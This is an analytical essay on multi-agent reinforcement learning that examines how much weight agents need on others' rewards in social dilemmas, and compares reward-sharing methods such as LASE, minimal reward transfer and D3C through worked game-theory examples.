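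An agent that affects more people also needs a smaller weight on their rewards to cooperate, if the social term adds those rewards up. In Apt and Schäfer's n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises each other player's by b. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which converts to a weight of c/(b(n − 1)) on the others' rewards. With c = 1 and b = 2, a player with one partner needs a weight of 1/2, and a player with ten needs 1/20. If the social term instead averages the others' rewards, as inequity aversion does with its penalties, the division by n − 1 cancels the effect of a larger group.

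*Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Kempe and Vorobeychik, 2021) lets the weight differ for each pair of players. A player invests in a public good if its neighbours' gains, each multiplied by the player's weight on that neighbour, add up to at least the player's net private cost. The paper then studies how a planner could produce a chosen pattern of investment at the lowest cost by changing the weights. If every weight costs the same to raise, the least costly way to get a player to invest is to raise its weight on the neighbour who gains the most from its investment.

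Concern for others therefore has the most effect in the most influential agents. If a designer can make only a few agents considerate, it makes sense to start with those, as Peysakhovich and Lerer found with the central agent in their star network. But this doesn't mean that each of them needs a stronger social preference than an ordinary agent would.

### What a learning agent responds to

A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely when it leads to a better return than expected. Mohamed and colleagues note that a term that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves the expected update unchanged. If F is such a term and π(a) is the probability of action a, its contribution to the update is

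F · Σₐ ∇π(a) = F · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a partner will earn 100 whatever the agent does. With a weight of 0.5, the social term adds 50 to the value of every action and favours none of them. Only the part of the partner's reward that the agent can change affects what it learns, and that part is the agent's influence on returns.

Agents A and B show the consequence. If an agent holds back with probability p, and learning adjusts a single score that controls p, the expected update to that score is proportional to

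p(1 − p) · (s · h − g)

With p = 0.5 and the same weight of 0.4 for both agents, this is −0.05 for A and +0.15 for B. A learns to harm its partner and B learns to hold back. For an agent with no influence, this value is −0.25 at any weight, so a larger weight would not change what it learns on average.

Demir and colleagues used Q-learning instead, where a constant raises the estimated value of every action equally, so the order of the actions doesn't change. In practice, a large constant can still make learning harder because small differences between actions become harder to detect. The result also applies only to additive preferences. Inequity aversion and social value orientation depend on how the others' rewards compare with the agent's own, so their social terms change when the agent earns more, even if the agent doesn't affect anyone else.

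### When temptation grows with influence

The weight an agent needs depends on both its gain and the harm it causes. If B gained 3 instead of 1 by making its partner lose 4, it would need a weight of 3/4, more than A's 1/2. Influential agents therefore need a heavier weight when their gain grows faster than the harm they can do.

In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues on unequal contributors, the more influential player needed a larger weight in one treatment and a smaller weight in another. The weight a player needs is what the player gives up divided by what the partner receives. In the misaligned treatment, the richer player had twice the partner's influence and needed ten times the weight (0.54 compared with 0.05). In the aligned treatment, the richer player had more than four times the partner's influence and needed a tenth of the weight. Only productivity affects the weight, because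 a larger endowment raises what the player gives up and what the partner receives in the same proportion.

Borah's king and peasants are another case where scale cancels out. The king needs a weight of 1/9 to hold back in the last round, as calculated earlier. A peasant who takes $30 gains $2.50 and costs the others $22.50 if nobody takes what is left, so the peasant needs the same weight, even though the king can do almost three times as much harm.

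If the king takes everything that is left, each dollar that a peasant leaves in the pool costs the peasant 33 cents and gives the king 33 cents. The peasant will therefore leave it only if their weight is at least 1, which is nine times the king's. Making the king considerate lowers the weight peasants need back to 1/9, which is another reason to start with the influential agent.

Influence and temptation can also rise together as a group grows. In Apt and Schäfer's public goods game, a fund multiplies all contributions and divides the result equally. Suppose the multiplier is 1.6. In a group of two, contributing 1 gives the other player 0.8 at a net cost of 0.2, so the contributor needs a weight of 0.25. In a group of ten, the same contribution gives the others a total of 1.44, but the contributor gets back only 0.16 and needs a weight of 0.58.

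How much damage a group suffers doesn't indicate the weight needed either. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game exists for every combination of a positive selfishness level and a ratio above 1 between the best possible welfare and the best that selfish players can sustain. A little concern for others may therefore be enough even when selfishness does great damage, and the reverse can also hold.

### Social terms that lose the size of the harm

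A multiplier has a stronger justification when the social term doesn't grow with the harm. The penalty in social value orientation doesn't, because the angle it uses depends only on the ratio of the rewards. Suppose an agent and its partner both have smoothed rewards of 10, and the agent then gains 1 by reducing its partner's reward by 2. The new rewards are 11 and 8, which puts the angle at 36°, 9° short of a 45° target. If the two start at 100 and the agent gains 10 by reducing its partner's reward by 20, the angle is again 36° and the penalty is the same. The agent's gain is ten times as large, so the penalty needs ten times the weight to offset it. An additive term would have grown tenfold without a change in weight.

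The penalty also has a ceiling. When rewards can't be negative, an agent with a 45° target can never be more than 45° (0.79 radians) from it. With the weight of 0.2 that McKee and colleagues used in their Harvest variant, the penalty is at most about 0.16 per step, however much harm the agent does.

Normalising rewards can also hide the size of a harm. Suppose A and B play in separate pairs. The smoothed reward of A's partner ranges from 8 to 10, and that of B's partner from 6 to 10. When each agent does as much harm as it can, its partner's normalised reward falls from 1 to 0, so a loss of 2 and a loss of 4 count the same. Doubling B's φ would restore the difference, but we can't tell from the range why B's partner has more to lose. The larger φ is a sensible correction if B is more powerful, but if B's partner just gets more reward per apple, it brings back the difference in reward scale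 that normalisation was meant to remove.

This argument does little to justify the larger φ of the wide-zap agents in Harvest, because all ten agents there share the same potential victims. When an agent that is ahead of the others removes two of them with one beam, it lowers two normalised rewards instead of one, so the social term roughly doubles with φ unchanged. The temptation to zap may also double if two absent rivals leave twice as many apples, but then the ratio of gain to harm stays the same.

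Discounting also shrinks harms that arrive late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 4 that arrives 200 steps later counts as only 0.54 when the agent acts, so agent B would need a weight of about 1.9 instead of 0.25. Harvest has this structure, since the apples that an overharvester destroys would have grown later in the game. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues delayed the social part of the reward for agents averse to being ahead, and its benefit disappeared. Raising the weight to 1.9 is a crude remedy for delay, because it greatly overcounts effects that arrive immediately. It would be better to penalize the agent for the expected future loss when it takes the apple.

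### Mistakes by influential agents cost more

The thresholds so far assume that an agent always takes the action it values more. Learning agents don't, and a mistake by B costs twice as much as a mistake by A. Economists often describe such behaviour with logit choice, a model that Hashidate also connects to altruism in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent holds back with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(s · h − g)))

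where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. At their threshold weights of 1/2 and 1/4, A and B are both indifferent, so each does harm half the time. A's partner loses 1 per round on average and B's partner loses 2. To bring the average loss down to 1, B must do harm only a quarter of the time. The table gives the weights that achieve this.

| λ | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (frequent mistakes) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
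| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 (fewer mistakes) | 0.50 | 0.39 |

When mistakes are frequent, the more influential agent needs the heavier weight. This may be the best theoretical case for φ, but it depends on how much harm the designer will accept. If the designer accepts an average loss of at most 0.5 and λ is 1, A needs a weight of 1.05 and B needs 0.74, so A again needs the heavier weight.

Logit mistakes become rarer the more they would reduce the agent's utility, but random exploration does not. Demir and colleagues' agents chose a random action 80 per cent of the time at first and 10 per cent after the first million steps of training. Changing φ does not change the effect of a random action. To limit the harm from random actions, a designer has to reduce either the exploration or the agent's power, as Li and Dennis did with the cooks who could blow up each other's pots.

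### One committed cooperator can be enough

A low selfishness level guarantees that a good outcome is stable, but a bad outcome may be stable too. Hashidate shows that both can be stable when the fear of being exploited is stronger than the temptation to exploit. Suppose mutual defection in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 1.5 instead of 1. Against a cooperator, a player still needs a weight of 1/3 to cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1.5 and raises the other's by 2.5, so the player needs a weight of 0.6. If both players have a weight of 0.5, each will do what it expects the other to do.

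Raising one player's weight above 0.6 removes the bad outcome. That player then cooperates whatever the other does, so the other needs a weight of only 1/3 to cooperate. In a group, the natural candidate for the heavier weight is an agent that interacts with many others, because all of them can then rely on it to cooperate. This may be part of what happened in Peysakhovich and Lerer's star network. Because this reasoning depends on the agent's position in the network, being able to do great harm to a single partner would not make an agent a better candidate.

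### Inequity aversion when an agent is ahead

An inequity-averse agent that is ahead incurs a penalty that grows with its lead. If an action raises its reward by g and lowers its partner's by h, the gap grows by g + h, so the agent avoids the action when β, the weight on being ahead, is at least g/(g + h). This threshold is 1/3 for A and 1/5 for B, so B, the more influential agent, again needs a weaker social preference.

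The agent with no influence is the one that needs a large β, because it can't help its partner and can only close the gap by earning less. In Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), a person who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, while a person with a β of 1 is willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt found this so implausible that they assumed β is always below 1.

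In Harvest, however, giving up an apple can be useful, because an apple left on the ground helps other apples grow. This benefit comes too late to affect the comparison of smoothed rewards, so the social term leaves out the harm of picking the apple. A larger β can make up for that omission.

Smoothing makes it easy to overdo this. An apple stays in an agent's smoothed reward for many steps, and the agent pays the penalty at each of them. With the settings of Demir and colleagues (γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9), the discounted total is

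β / (1 − γ²λ) ≈ 8.5 · β

for an agent that stays ahead of everyone. Such an agent stops gaining from apples when β reaches about 0.12, not 1. Their β of 0.05 in Harvest takes away about 42 per cent of an apple's value. A φ of 6 would take away more than twice its value, if the method didn't also shrink the gaps by normalising them. Mohamed and colleagues saw what happens past this point. In Cleanup, agents that knew one another's true rewards and had a strong penalty on being ahead stopped eating, and harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs.

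### Too much concern

Additive preferences can make an agent lower the total reward when its weight on others rises above 1. An agent with a weight of 1.5 will give up 1.4 to give its partner 1, because it values the result as a gain of 0.1, even though the two together lose 0.4. A multiplier can easily cause this, since a φ of 3 turns a moderate weight of 0.5 into 1.5. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) exclude such weights from their model because they take altruism to mean caring about others' costs at most as much as one's own.

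A designer who wants a multiplier could avoid the problem by applying it to the weight on social welfare instead. A welfare weight of 1 is equivalent to a weight of 1/2 on the partner's reward. Tripling the welfare weight raises the weight on the partner's reward to 3/4, and no multiplier can raise it above 1.

Moderate concern for others can achieve most of the possible gain, even in games that seem to require extreme concern. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for Cournot competition and for a version of the tragedy of the commons. Close to the best outcome, a player who takes slightly more makes a real gain while total welfare hardly falls, so the appeal factor has no upper limit. But in the Cournot game that Yao and colleagues gave to language models, two agents who each put a weight of 0.5 on the other's earnings each produce 4.3 units and earn 27.6, which is 82 per cent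 of the way from the selfish 25 to the best possible 28.1. With a weight of 2, they produce too little and earn only 27.

Even a weight below 1 on other people's costs can keep a group in a bad outcome. Suppose two people each choose between a service that costs 10 and one that costs 2, and people who choose the same service split its cost. Both start with the expensive one and pay 5 each. A selfish person would switch and pay 2, the other would follow, and both would end up paying 1. But switching alone saves a person 3 and costs the other 5, so someone with a weight of 0.6 on the other's costs has no reason to switch. If both have that weight, they can keep paying a total of 10 instead of 2.

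This example reaches the worst case that Chen and colleagues prove for such games. With n players who all put a weight of s on the others' costs, the total cost in equilibrium can be up to n/(1 − s) times the lowest possible, which is five times here. An agent needs less concern for the others to stay in place when its departure would hurt them more, so an influential agent with a large multiplier is especially easy to trap. But in another class of games that they studied, altruism leaves the worst-case bound unchanged. In linear congestion games, it raises that bound from 2.5 to 3 times the lowest possible cost, while lowering their bound for the best equilibrium from 2 to 1.

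Tying weights to influence also gives agents in the same group different weights, and such mixed groups can do worse than uniformly selfish ones. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves this for the worst case in a traffic model, where three routes are enough to produce the effect. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) finds that adding altruists can lower or raise the number of cooperators, depending on the payoffs. In both models, each individual is too small to noticeably affect anyone else. The results are therefore a warning about unequal weights in general, but they don't show what happens when the most influential agents get the heavier weights.

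### Envy grows with influence too

Because φ also multiplies the weight on being behind, it makes an agent readier to harm those ahead of it. According to Fehr and Schmidt, a person who is behind will give up one dollar if this reduces the other's payoff by (1 + α)/α dollars, where α is the weight on being behind. With the α of 0.05 that Demir and colleagues used in Coins, the other would have to lose $21. A φ of 13.5, their largest, brings this down to about $2.50. In Harvest, where α is already 3, a φ of 6 lowers it only from $1.33 to $1.06. (These figures are for unnormalised rewards and leave out smoothing.)

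Influence strengthens envy in the same way it strengthens concern. If A falls behind and can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce its partner's by 2, it will do so once α is above 1. In the same position, B can give up 1 to reduce its partner's reward by 4, and will do so once α is above 1/3. Multiplying α for influential agents therefore adds to a motive that their influence has already strengthened.

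Beams let an agent do even more harm relative to the reward it gives up. In the version of Harvest where an agent loses 1 by firing and the target loses 50 if hit, an α of just over 0.02 is enough for one agent to fire at another that is well ahead. Mohamed and colleagues trained seven agents in this version with inequity aversion and access to one another's true rewards. The agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average return was −1,935.

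Envy can also make an influential agent withdraw its help. Fehr and Schmidt show that, under certain conditions, a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if the others care a great deal about equality, because anyone who contributes falls behind the one who doesn't. Similarly, if a gatekeeper shares a channel with one selfish farmer, a large φ on both weights could strengthen the gatekeeper's reason to share water while ahead, but also to shut the gate after falling behind.

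## Should an agent care more for those who influence it?

A designer could instead reverse the rule so that the neighbours give extra weight to the gatekeeper because the gate affects their harvests. This achieves little if it only changes the neighbours' objectives, because the gatekeeper still gains by shutting the gate. Some researchers therefore let agents give away part of their reward, which changes the gatekeeper's reward.

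Suppose each agent i gives a share wᵢⱼ of its reward to agent j and keeps the remainder, wᵢᵢ. Agent j then learns from

total rewardⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · rᵢ

This is an additive social preference in which j puts a weight of wᵢⱼ on i's reward. A gift therefore makes the recipient care about the giver's reward. A neighbour who shares the harvest with an influential gatekeeper gives the gatekeeper a reason to care about that harvest. A larger φ is meant to have a similar effect, but here the neighbour gives up part of the harvest to achieve it.

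### How LASE sets a gift

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built agents that decide at every step how much to give to whom. Their algorithm, LASE, sets the share that agent i gives to agent j as

wᵢⱼ = (Qᵢ − baselineᵢⱼ) / ((N − 1) · (max Qᵢ − min Qᵢ))

Qᵢ is the return agent i expects given the actions everyone has just taken. To find the baseline, i holds everyone else's action fixed, estimates its return for each action j could have taken, and averages these returns, weighting each by how likely j was to take that action. Agent i cannot see what j sees, so one neural network estimates j's view from i's, and another predicts j's action from that estimate. The numerator is thus a version of niceness, and the denominator contains the difference between the highest and lowest expected returns j could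 have given i. Dividing by N − 1, the number of other agents, caps each gift at an equal fraction of the giver's reward, so an agent can never give away more than it has.

In the earlier gate example, with 10 sacks for an open gate and 5 for a shut one, the baseline is 7.5 if the neighbour thinks both are equally likely. If the gate opens, the share is (10 − 7.5)/5 = 0.5, so the neighbour hands over half of that week's harvest. In a group of four, the cap would reduce this share to a sixth. If the gate stays shut, the formula gives −0.5, which would mean taking reward from the gatekeeper, but LASE replaces negative shares with zero. By contrast, the agents in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* can earn a bonus by harming an agent that has harmed them.

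The normalisation removes the size of the influence. If the gate were worth only half a sack instead of five, the top and bottom of the fraction would both shrink tenfold and the neighbour would still give away half the harvest. LASE therefore bases its gifts on how good an agent's actions were for the giver, compared with what that agent could have done and what the giver expected, rather than on how much the agent influences returns. For an agent with no influence, the formula divides zero by zero, and small errors in the estimated returns could produce a large gift.

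The comparison with expectations creates another difficulty. If the neighbour predicts a 90 per cent chance that the gate will open, the gift for opening it falls to a tenth of the harvest, and a gatekeeper who is certain to open it gets nothing. Kong and colleagues derive the same rule for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the gift for cooperating equals 1 minus the predicted probability of cooperation. In the version they tested, each player receives 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who exploits a cooperator receives 1.2, and the exploited player receives −0.2.

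In the simplified equations, two such agents settle at cooperating five times in six. An agent that cooperates then receives a sixth of its partner's reward as a gift. Against a cooperator, an agent ends up with 1 whether it cooperates (5/6 + 1/6) or defects (5/6 of 1.2), and against a defector it ends up with 0 either way. If cooperation became more reliable, the gifts would shrink and defecting would again earn more reward. The trained agents cooperated about 93 per cent of the time, more often than the simplified equations predict.

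Kong and colleagues also tried a version without predictions, in which the baseline treats all of j's actions as equally likely. A reliable gatekeeper would keep receiving gifts under this version. Agents using it learned slightly more slowly and earned slightly less than those using the full version. The full version's gifts were 11 to 35 per cent smaller, depending on the game.

### Cooperation, fairness and exploitation

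Kong and colleagues tested LASE in a stag hunt, a snowdrift game and small versions of Coins and Cleanup, with five training runs in each. In the stag hunt, four agents can each catch a hare for 1 point or join others to catch a stag for 10 points shared between them, and each agent leaves after one catch. In the snowdrift game, clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points but takes 4 from the agent that clears it. LASE came close to the maximum group total of 20 points in the stag hunt and 120 in the snowdrift game. In Coins and Cleanup, it earned more than selfish learning, inequity aversion, the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues and an earlier gifting method, but less than agents trained on the group's total reward.

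LASE's advantage was largest in Cleanup. With eight agents on a bigger map, LASE groups earned 56.5 on average, compared with 20.8 for inequity aversion and 0.1 for selfish agents. In the eight-agent snowdrift game, LASE barely beat inequity aversion, 232.6 to 227.8.

The results on fairness are weaker. Kong and colleagues measured equality as 1 minus the Gini index, so 1 means equal rewards. In Cleanup, LASE scored 0.80, inequity aversion 0.71 and agents trained on the group total 0.50. Selfish agents scored 0.82 and those with the influence reward 0.89, but both earned almost no reward. In the run that Kong and colleagues show in detail, one of the four LASE agents did all the cleaning and never ate an apple, while the other three sent it gifts. If three collectors earn the same amount and a cleaner earns nothing, the equality score is 0.75 even without gifts.

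Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object to counting gifts at all, because a gift exists only in the training signal, while the task rewards agents for collecting apples and the cleaner collects none. This objection is strong if the apples stand for something the cleaner needs, but not if the reward is money or another good that agents can hand over.

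LASE does better at protecting the giver. Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent with an agent that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that acted at random. The LASE agent gave the most to the cleaner and the least to the apple-picker. They then trained one LASE agent alongside three selfish learners, and one of the selfish learners took up cleaning. When they replaced the LASE agent with one trained on the group total, the group earned about as much, but the replacement did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

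LASE agents need their own rewards and the others' actions, but not the others' rewards. This is an advantage over ordinary inequity aversion, although Mohamed and colleagues have since trained agents with standard social preferences under the same restriction. Each gift is a share of the giver's reward at that moment, so if a cleaner does something useful while the collectors are between apples, they have nothing to give it.

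### The least that agents need to share

A designer who knows the game's payoffs can calculate the necessary reward transfers in advance. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), the players sign a binding agreement before the game. The agreement is a transfer matrix, in which the entry tᵢⱼ is the share of player i's reward that goes to player j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entry tᵢᵢ is the share that player i keeps. The general self-interest level is the largest share that every player can keep while cooperation remains the best choice for each, whatever the others do.

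To find it, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It maximises z under these conditions:

- Every player keeps at least z of its own reward.
- Every share lies between 0 and 1, and each player's shares add up to 1.
- For every combination of the others' actions, a player's reward after transfers is at least as high from cooperating as from defecting.

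The last condition has to hold for each of n players against 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so the calculation is impractical for large groups. In one test, it took 86 seconds for 17 players, and the time roughly tripled with each extra player.

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. If each player keeps a share s of its reward and transfers the rest to the other, a defector keeps s of its gain but receives 3 · (1 − s) less in transfers. These amounts are equal at s = 3/4, where each player weights the other's reward a third as much as its own. This is the same threshold as under the additive preference.

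Willis and colleagues extend this game to three players in two ways. In the symmetrical version, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two. In the cyclical version, a cooperator gives all 3 to one particular player, so player 1 helps player 2, player 2 helps player 3 and player 3 helps player 1. In both versions, a player who defects gains 1.

If everyone divides their gifts equally, the players can keep 3/5 of their reward in either version. In the cyclical version, however, half of each gift goes to a player who has no effect on the giver. If each player instead gives only to the one who helps it, a quarter is enough and everyone keeps 3/4:

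| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From player 1** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **From player 2** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| **From player 3** | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Players in the symmetrical version can't keep more of their reward this way, because each depends on both of the others. The difference between the versions grows with group size. With ten players, the share they can keep falls to 1/4 in the symmetrical version but stays at 3/4 in the cyclical one. Willis and colleagues also arrange players in a circle where each affects all the others, with the effect halving at every step away. Even in a very large circle, players can keep 3/7 of their reward by giving only to their two nearest neighbours.

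### One central player

In Tycoon, another game from Willis and colleagues, one central player, the tycoon, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with every other player at once and must choose the same action for all of them. The others play only with the tycoon. With five partners, the tycoon's cooperation is worth 15 points to the group, while each partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to the tycoon.

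The tycoon can keep 3/8 of its reward and has to give 1/8 to each of the five partners. In return, the partners must give it shares that add up to 5/8, for example 1/8 each. The tycoon gives away so much because five players affect its reward and it has to motivate all of them. With 100 partners, it could keep only about 3 per cent.

Although the tycoon has five times as much influence on the group as a partner has on the tycoon, it doesn't need a stronger social preference. After the transfers, the tycoon weights its own reward by 3/8 and each partner's by 1/8, a ratio of one third. Each partner likewise weights the tycoon's reward one third as much as its own. By defecting, the tycoon gains five times what a partner gains and does five times the harm, so the factor of five cancels, as the scale did for Borah's king.

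The partners also keep 3/8 of their reward. They have another half left to give away, since keeping it would tempt them to defect, and they may give it to anyone else. If all of it goes to the tycoon, full cooperation leaves the tycoon with 15 points and each partner with 3, the same as if nobody had shared anything. If the partners divide it among themselves, the tycoon ends up with 7.5 and each partner with 4.5. Cooperation is the best choice under both arrangements, so the need for cooperation doesn't determine who should get that half.

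The minimal transfers also don't always give a larger share to a more influential player. Willis and colleagues triple one player's payoffs in the two-player game. The low earner's defection then reduces the high earner's payoff by 9, while the high earner's defection reduces the low earner's by 3, so the low earner has more influence in points. If both keep half their reward, the high earner needs to give the low earner only 1/18 of its reward, while the low earner has to give the high earner 1/2. The low earner gains only 1 from defecting, so a small share of the high earner's loss of 9 is enough to deter it.

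All of this assumes binding agreements, a currency that every player values equally, and players who already know the game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) followed up with learning agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, but tested only equal sharing. They first trained seven agents to be selfish, then raised the share each gave away until the group did as well as it could. The agents could keep about 29 per cent of their reward in Harvest and 25 per cent in Cleanup, compared with 14 per cent if they had pooled everything. The paper leaves unequal transfers to future work and suggests they might help most in groups with different types of agents.

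### Tokens and "social influence"

A 2026 method has "social influence" in its name but measures something other than influence. It builds on MATE, in which agents exchange tokens that count as extra reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours a token. Each neighbour replies with a positive token if it is also doing at least as well as it expected, counting the token it received, and with a negative token otherwise.

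The designer has to choose the token's size. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, calculate that in a Prisoner's Dilemma it must be at least as large as both P − S and (T − R)/3, where P is the payoff for mutual defection and the other letters have the same meaning as before. The minimum is 1 for the payoffs in their example. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the minimum rises to 10, although the dilemma is otherwise the same. *MEDIATE* (2024) was an earlier attempt to avoid setting the token by hand.

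Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026), in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange*, let the token's size vary. In their method, SI-MATE, each agent adds up how much better or worse than expected it and its neighbours have just done. The "social influence" is the change in this sum since the previous step. When an agent has just earned a reward, it sends all its neighbours a token equal to the rise if the sum has risen, or subtracts α times the fall from its own reward if the sum has fallen.

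Suppose an agent takes another's coin, gaining 1 while the owner loses 2, and neither change was expected. If the sum was zero, it falls to −1. With the α of 2 that Mizuno and colleagues used, the thief loses 2 and ends the step with −1. But if a third agent finds a coin at the same moment, the sum stays at zero and the thief keeps its point. The calculation doesn't compare the outcome with what would have happened if the thief had acted differently, so it measures neither influence on returns nor influence on behaviour. The tokens also go to all neighbours alike, whether or not they helped.

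In a four-agent version of Coins, with five runs per method, SI-MATE earned about 50 per cent more than MATE with a token of 1 and slightly more than MATE with a hand-tuned token of 1.5. The agents didn't learn to cooperate without the self-punishment, a penalty on an agent whose gain coincides with a loss to the group. This penalty is closer to making agents care about those they harm than to rewarding those who help them. The designer still has to choose α.

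DRIVE, the method Altmann and colleagues propose, has no such number to set. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours, and each replies with its own average reward minus that figure. DRIVE then uses the lowest reply to shift reward between them, so the transfers grow and shrink with the payoffs. But the transfers respond to gaps in reward rather than to influence, and an agent that reported too low a reward would give up less.

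### Paying the gatekeeper

The two directions of concern lead to different results at the gate. Suppose the gatekeeper gains one sack a week by shutting it, and the neighbour loses five. The table shows what each ends up with, assuming the gatekeeper opens the gate when it loses nothing by doing so.

| Arrangement | Gate | Gatekeeper's gain | Neighbour's harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cares about the other | Shut | 1 | 5 |
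| The neighbour cares about the gatekeeper but gives nothing | Shut | 1 | 5 |
| The gatekeeper puts a weight of 1/5 on the neighbour's harvest | Open | 0 | 10 |
| The neighbour gives a fixed fifth of the harvest | Open | 2 | 8 |
| The neighbour gives by the LASE formula | Open 90% of the time | 1 | 8.6 |
| The neighbour gives by LASE without predictions | Open | 5 | 5 |

The fixed share leaves both sides better off than selfishness does, so both would have reason to agree to it. The third arrangement, by contrast, works only if the designer controls the gatekeeper's objective. A gatekeeper who cares about its neighbours will also keep the gate open for one who never helps to mend the channel, whereas an agent using LASE stops giving to those who do nothing for it.

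But a gatekeeper who understood LASE's formula could exploit it more subtly. LASE gives more for unexpected help, so the gatekeeper would open the gate only about 45 per cent of the time. This would bring the gatekeeper about 3 sacks a week instead of 1 and leave the neighbour with 4.8, less than if the gate had always been shut and no gifts given. An ordinary learner would not look for this strategy, because it treats the neighbour's predictions as fixed. Kong and colleagues tested LASE against fixed behaviours and ordinary selfish learners, but not against an agent that plans how to change LASE's predictions.

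Gifts also don't help those who have nothing to give. Suppose another farmer lives at the end of the channel, depends on the gate and has no effect on anyone else's harvest. Nobody has a reason to send this farmer a gift, and the farmer has to give up part of the harvest to get any water. If the farmer loses health instead of grain, the farmer may have nothing to give, and the gatekeeper then has no reason to open the gate for the farmer. A gatekeeper who cares about others because it influences them would count that loss like any other.

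## Can the weights be learned instead of set by hand?

Demir and colleagues set φ by hand, and minimal transfers need a designer who already knows the payoffs. During training, other methods adjust the weight each agent gives to the others' rewards. Their inventors were trying to produce cooperation, not to make concern depend on influence, but that may still happen, depending on what causes the weights to change.

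### D3C and the price of anarchy

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee et al., 2022) starts from the price of anarchy, a measure of how much a group loses through selfishness. Each agent tries to keep its own loss small, and the price of anarchy is the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. A value of 1 means that selfish play adds nothing to the group's total loss.

In the traffic example, four drivers share two routes, and each driver takes 65 minutes. Then a shortcut opens. Whatever the others do, each driver saves time by switching to it, but when all four switch, everyone takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

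D3C changes the losses that agents try to reduce. As with the gifts in LASE, each agent i divides its original loss fᵢ into shares aᵢⱼ, and agent j learns from

Lⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ · fᵢ

Agent i decides how much of its loss agent j must take into account. Initially, each agent keeps 99 per cent of its own loss.

Calculating the price of anarchy exactly would require finding the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, which is impractical in most games. Gemp and colleagues therefore consider only the short line between the agents' current strategies and the ones they will reach after the next learning step. They prove that, for small enough steps, the price of anarchy on this line is at most the largest of the agents' individual values

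ρᵢ = 1 + Δt · max(0, d/dt log Lᵢ + ‖∇ᵢLᵢ‖² / (μ̄ · Lᵢ))

Here Δt is the step size and μ̄ is a constant the designer chooses. The first term inside the brackets is how fast agent i's loss is rising, and the second grows with how much agent i could still reduce its loss by changing its own strategy. Each agent adjusts its shares to lower its own ρᵢ. In the experiments, Gemp and colleagues dropped the logarithm, so that losses could be negative, and replaced the second term with a constant ε. With ε at zero, an agent changes its shares only when its loss is rising.

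In the two-player version of their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses a level of cooperation x between 0 and 1, and player 1's loss is x₁² + (1 − x₂)². Suppose both start at 1 and reduce x to lower the x² term in their own loss. Both losses fall from 1 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, the best joint outcome, then climb back to 1 if the players continue to x = 0. At x = 0.3, player 1's own move lowers its loss at a rate of 0.36, but player 2's move raises it at a rate of 0.84. Player 1 therefore makes player 2 give more weight to player 1's loss, and player 2 does the same to player 1. In the run that Gemp and colleagues show, both players ended up minimising the average of the two losses.

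With ten players, D3C lowered the price of anarchy from 10/9 to 1 in the original game and from 10 to 1 in a harsher version, over 1,000 runs of each. It also brought the four drivers close to the best possible commute and shortened commutes on average in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

### Does D3C's weight follow influence?

At first it does. Near the selfish starting point, the pressure on agent i to raise aᵢⱼ is

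‖∇ⱼfᵢ‖²

which is the square of how strongly agent j's strategy affects agent i's loss. If one neighbour affects agent i twice as much as another, the pressure to make that neighbour count agent i's loss is four times as great. Gemp and colleagues don't point this out, but it follows from their update rule. The affected agent sets the weight and the influential agent has to act on it, so a powerful agent can't opt out of caring.

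A player with more influence may raise its weight on the other player's loss faster but end with a lower weight. In one game used to test D3C, player 1's loss is x₁² and player 2's is x₂² − 1.1x₁², so only player 1 can affect the other. Each unit of loss that player 1 accepts reduces player 2's loss by 1.1 units. If both players are selfish, both losses end at zero. With D3C, player 1 ended with a loss of 1.08 and player 2 with a loss of −1.16, and player 1 weighted its own loss about 1.1 times as heavily as player 2's. At exactly 1.1, player 1 is indifferent to helping, because the weighted increase in its own loss equals the weighted reduction in player 2's. If D3C generally stops near this threshold, a player whose help was worth twice as much would end with about half as much weight on the other player's loss, relative to its own.

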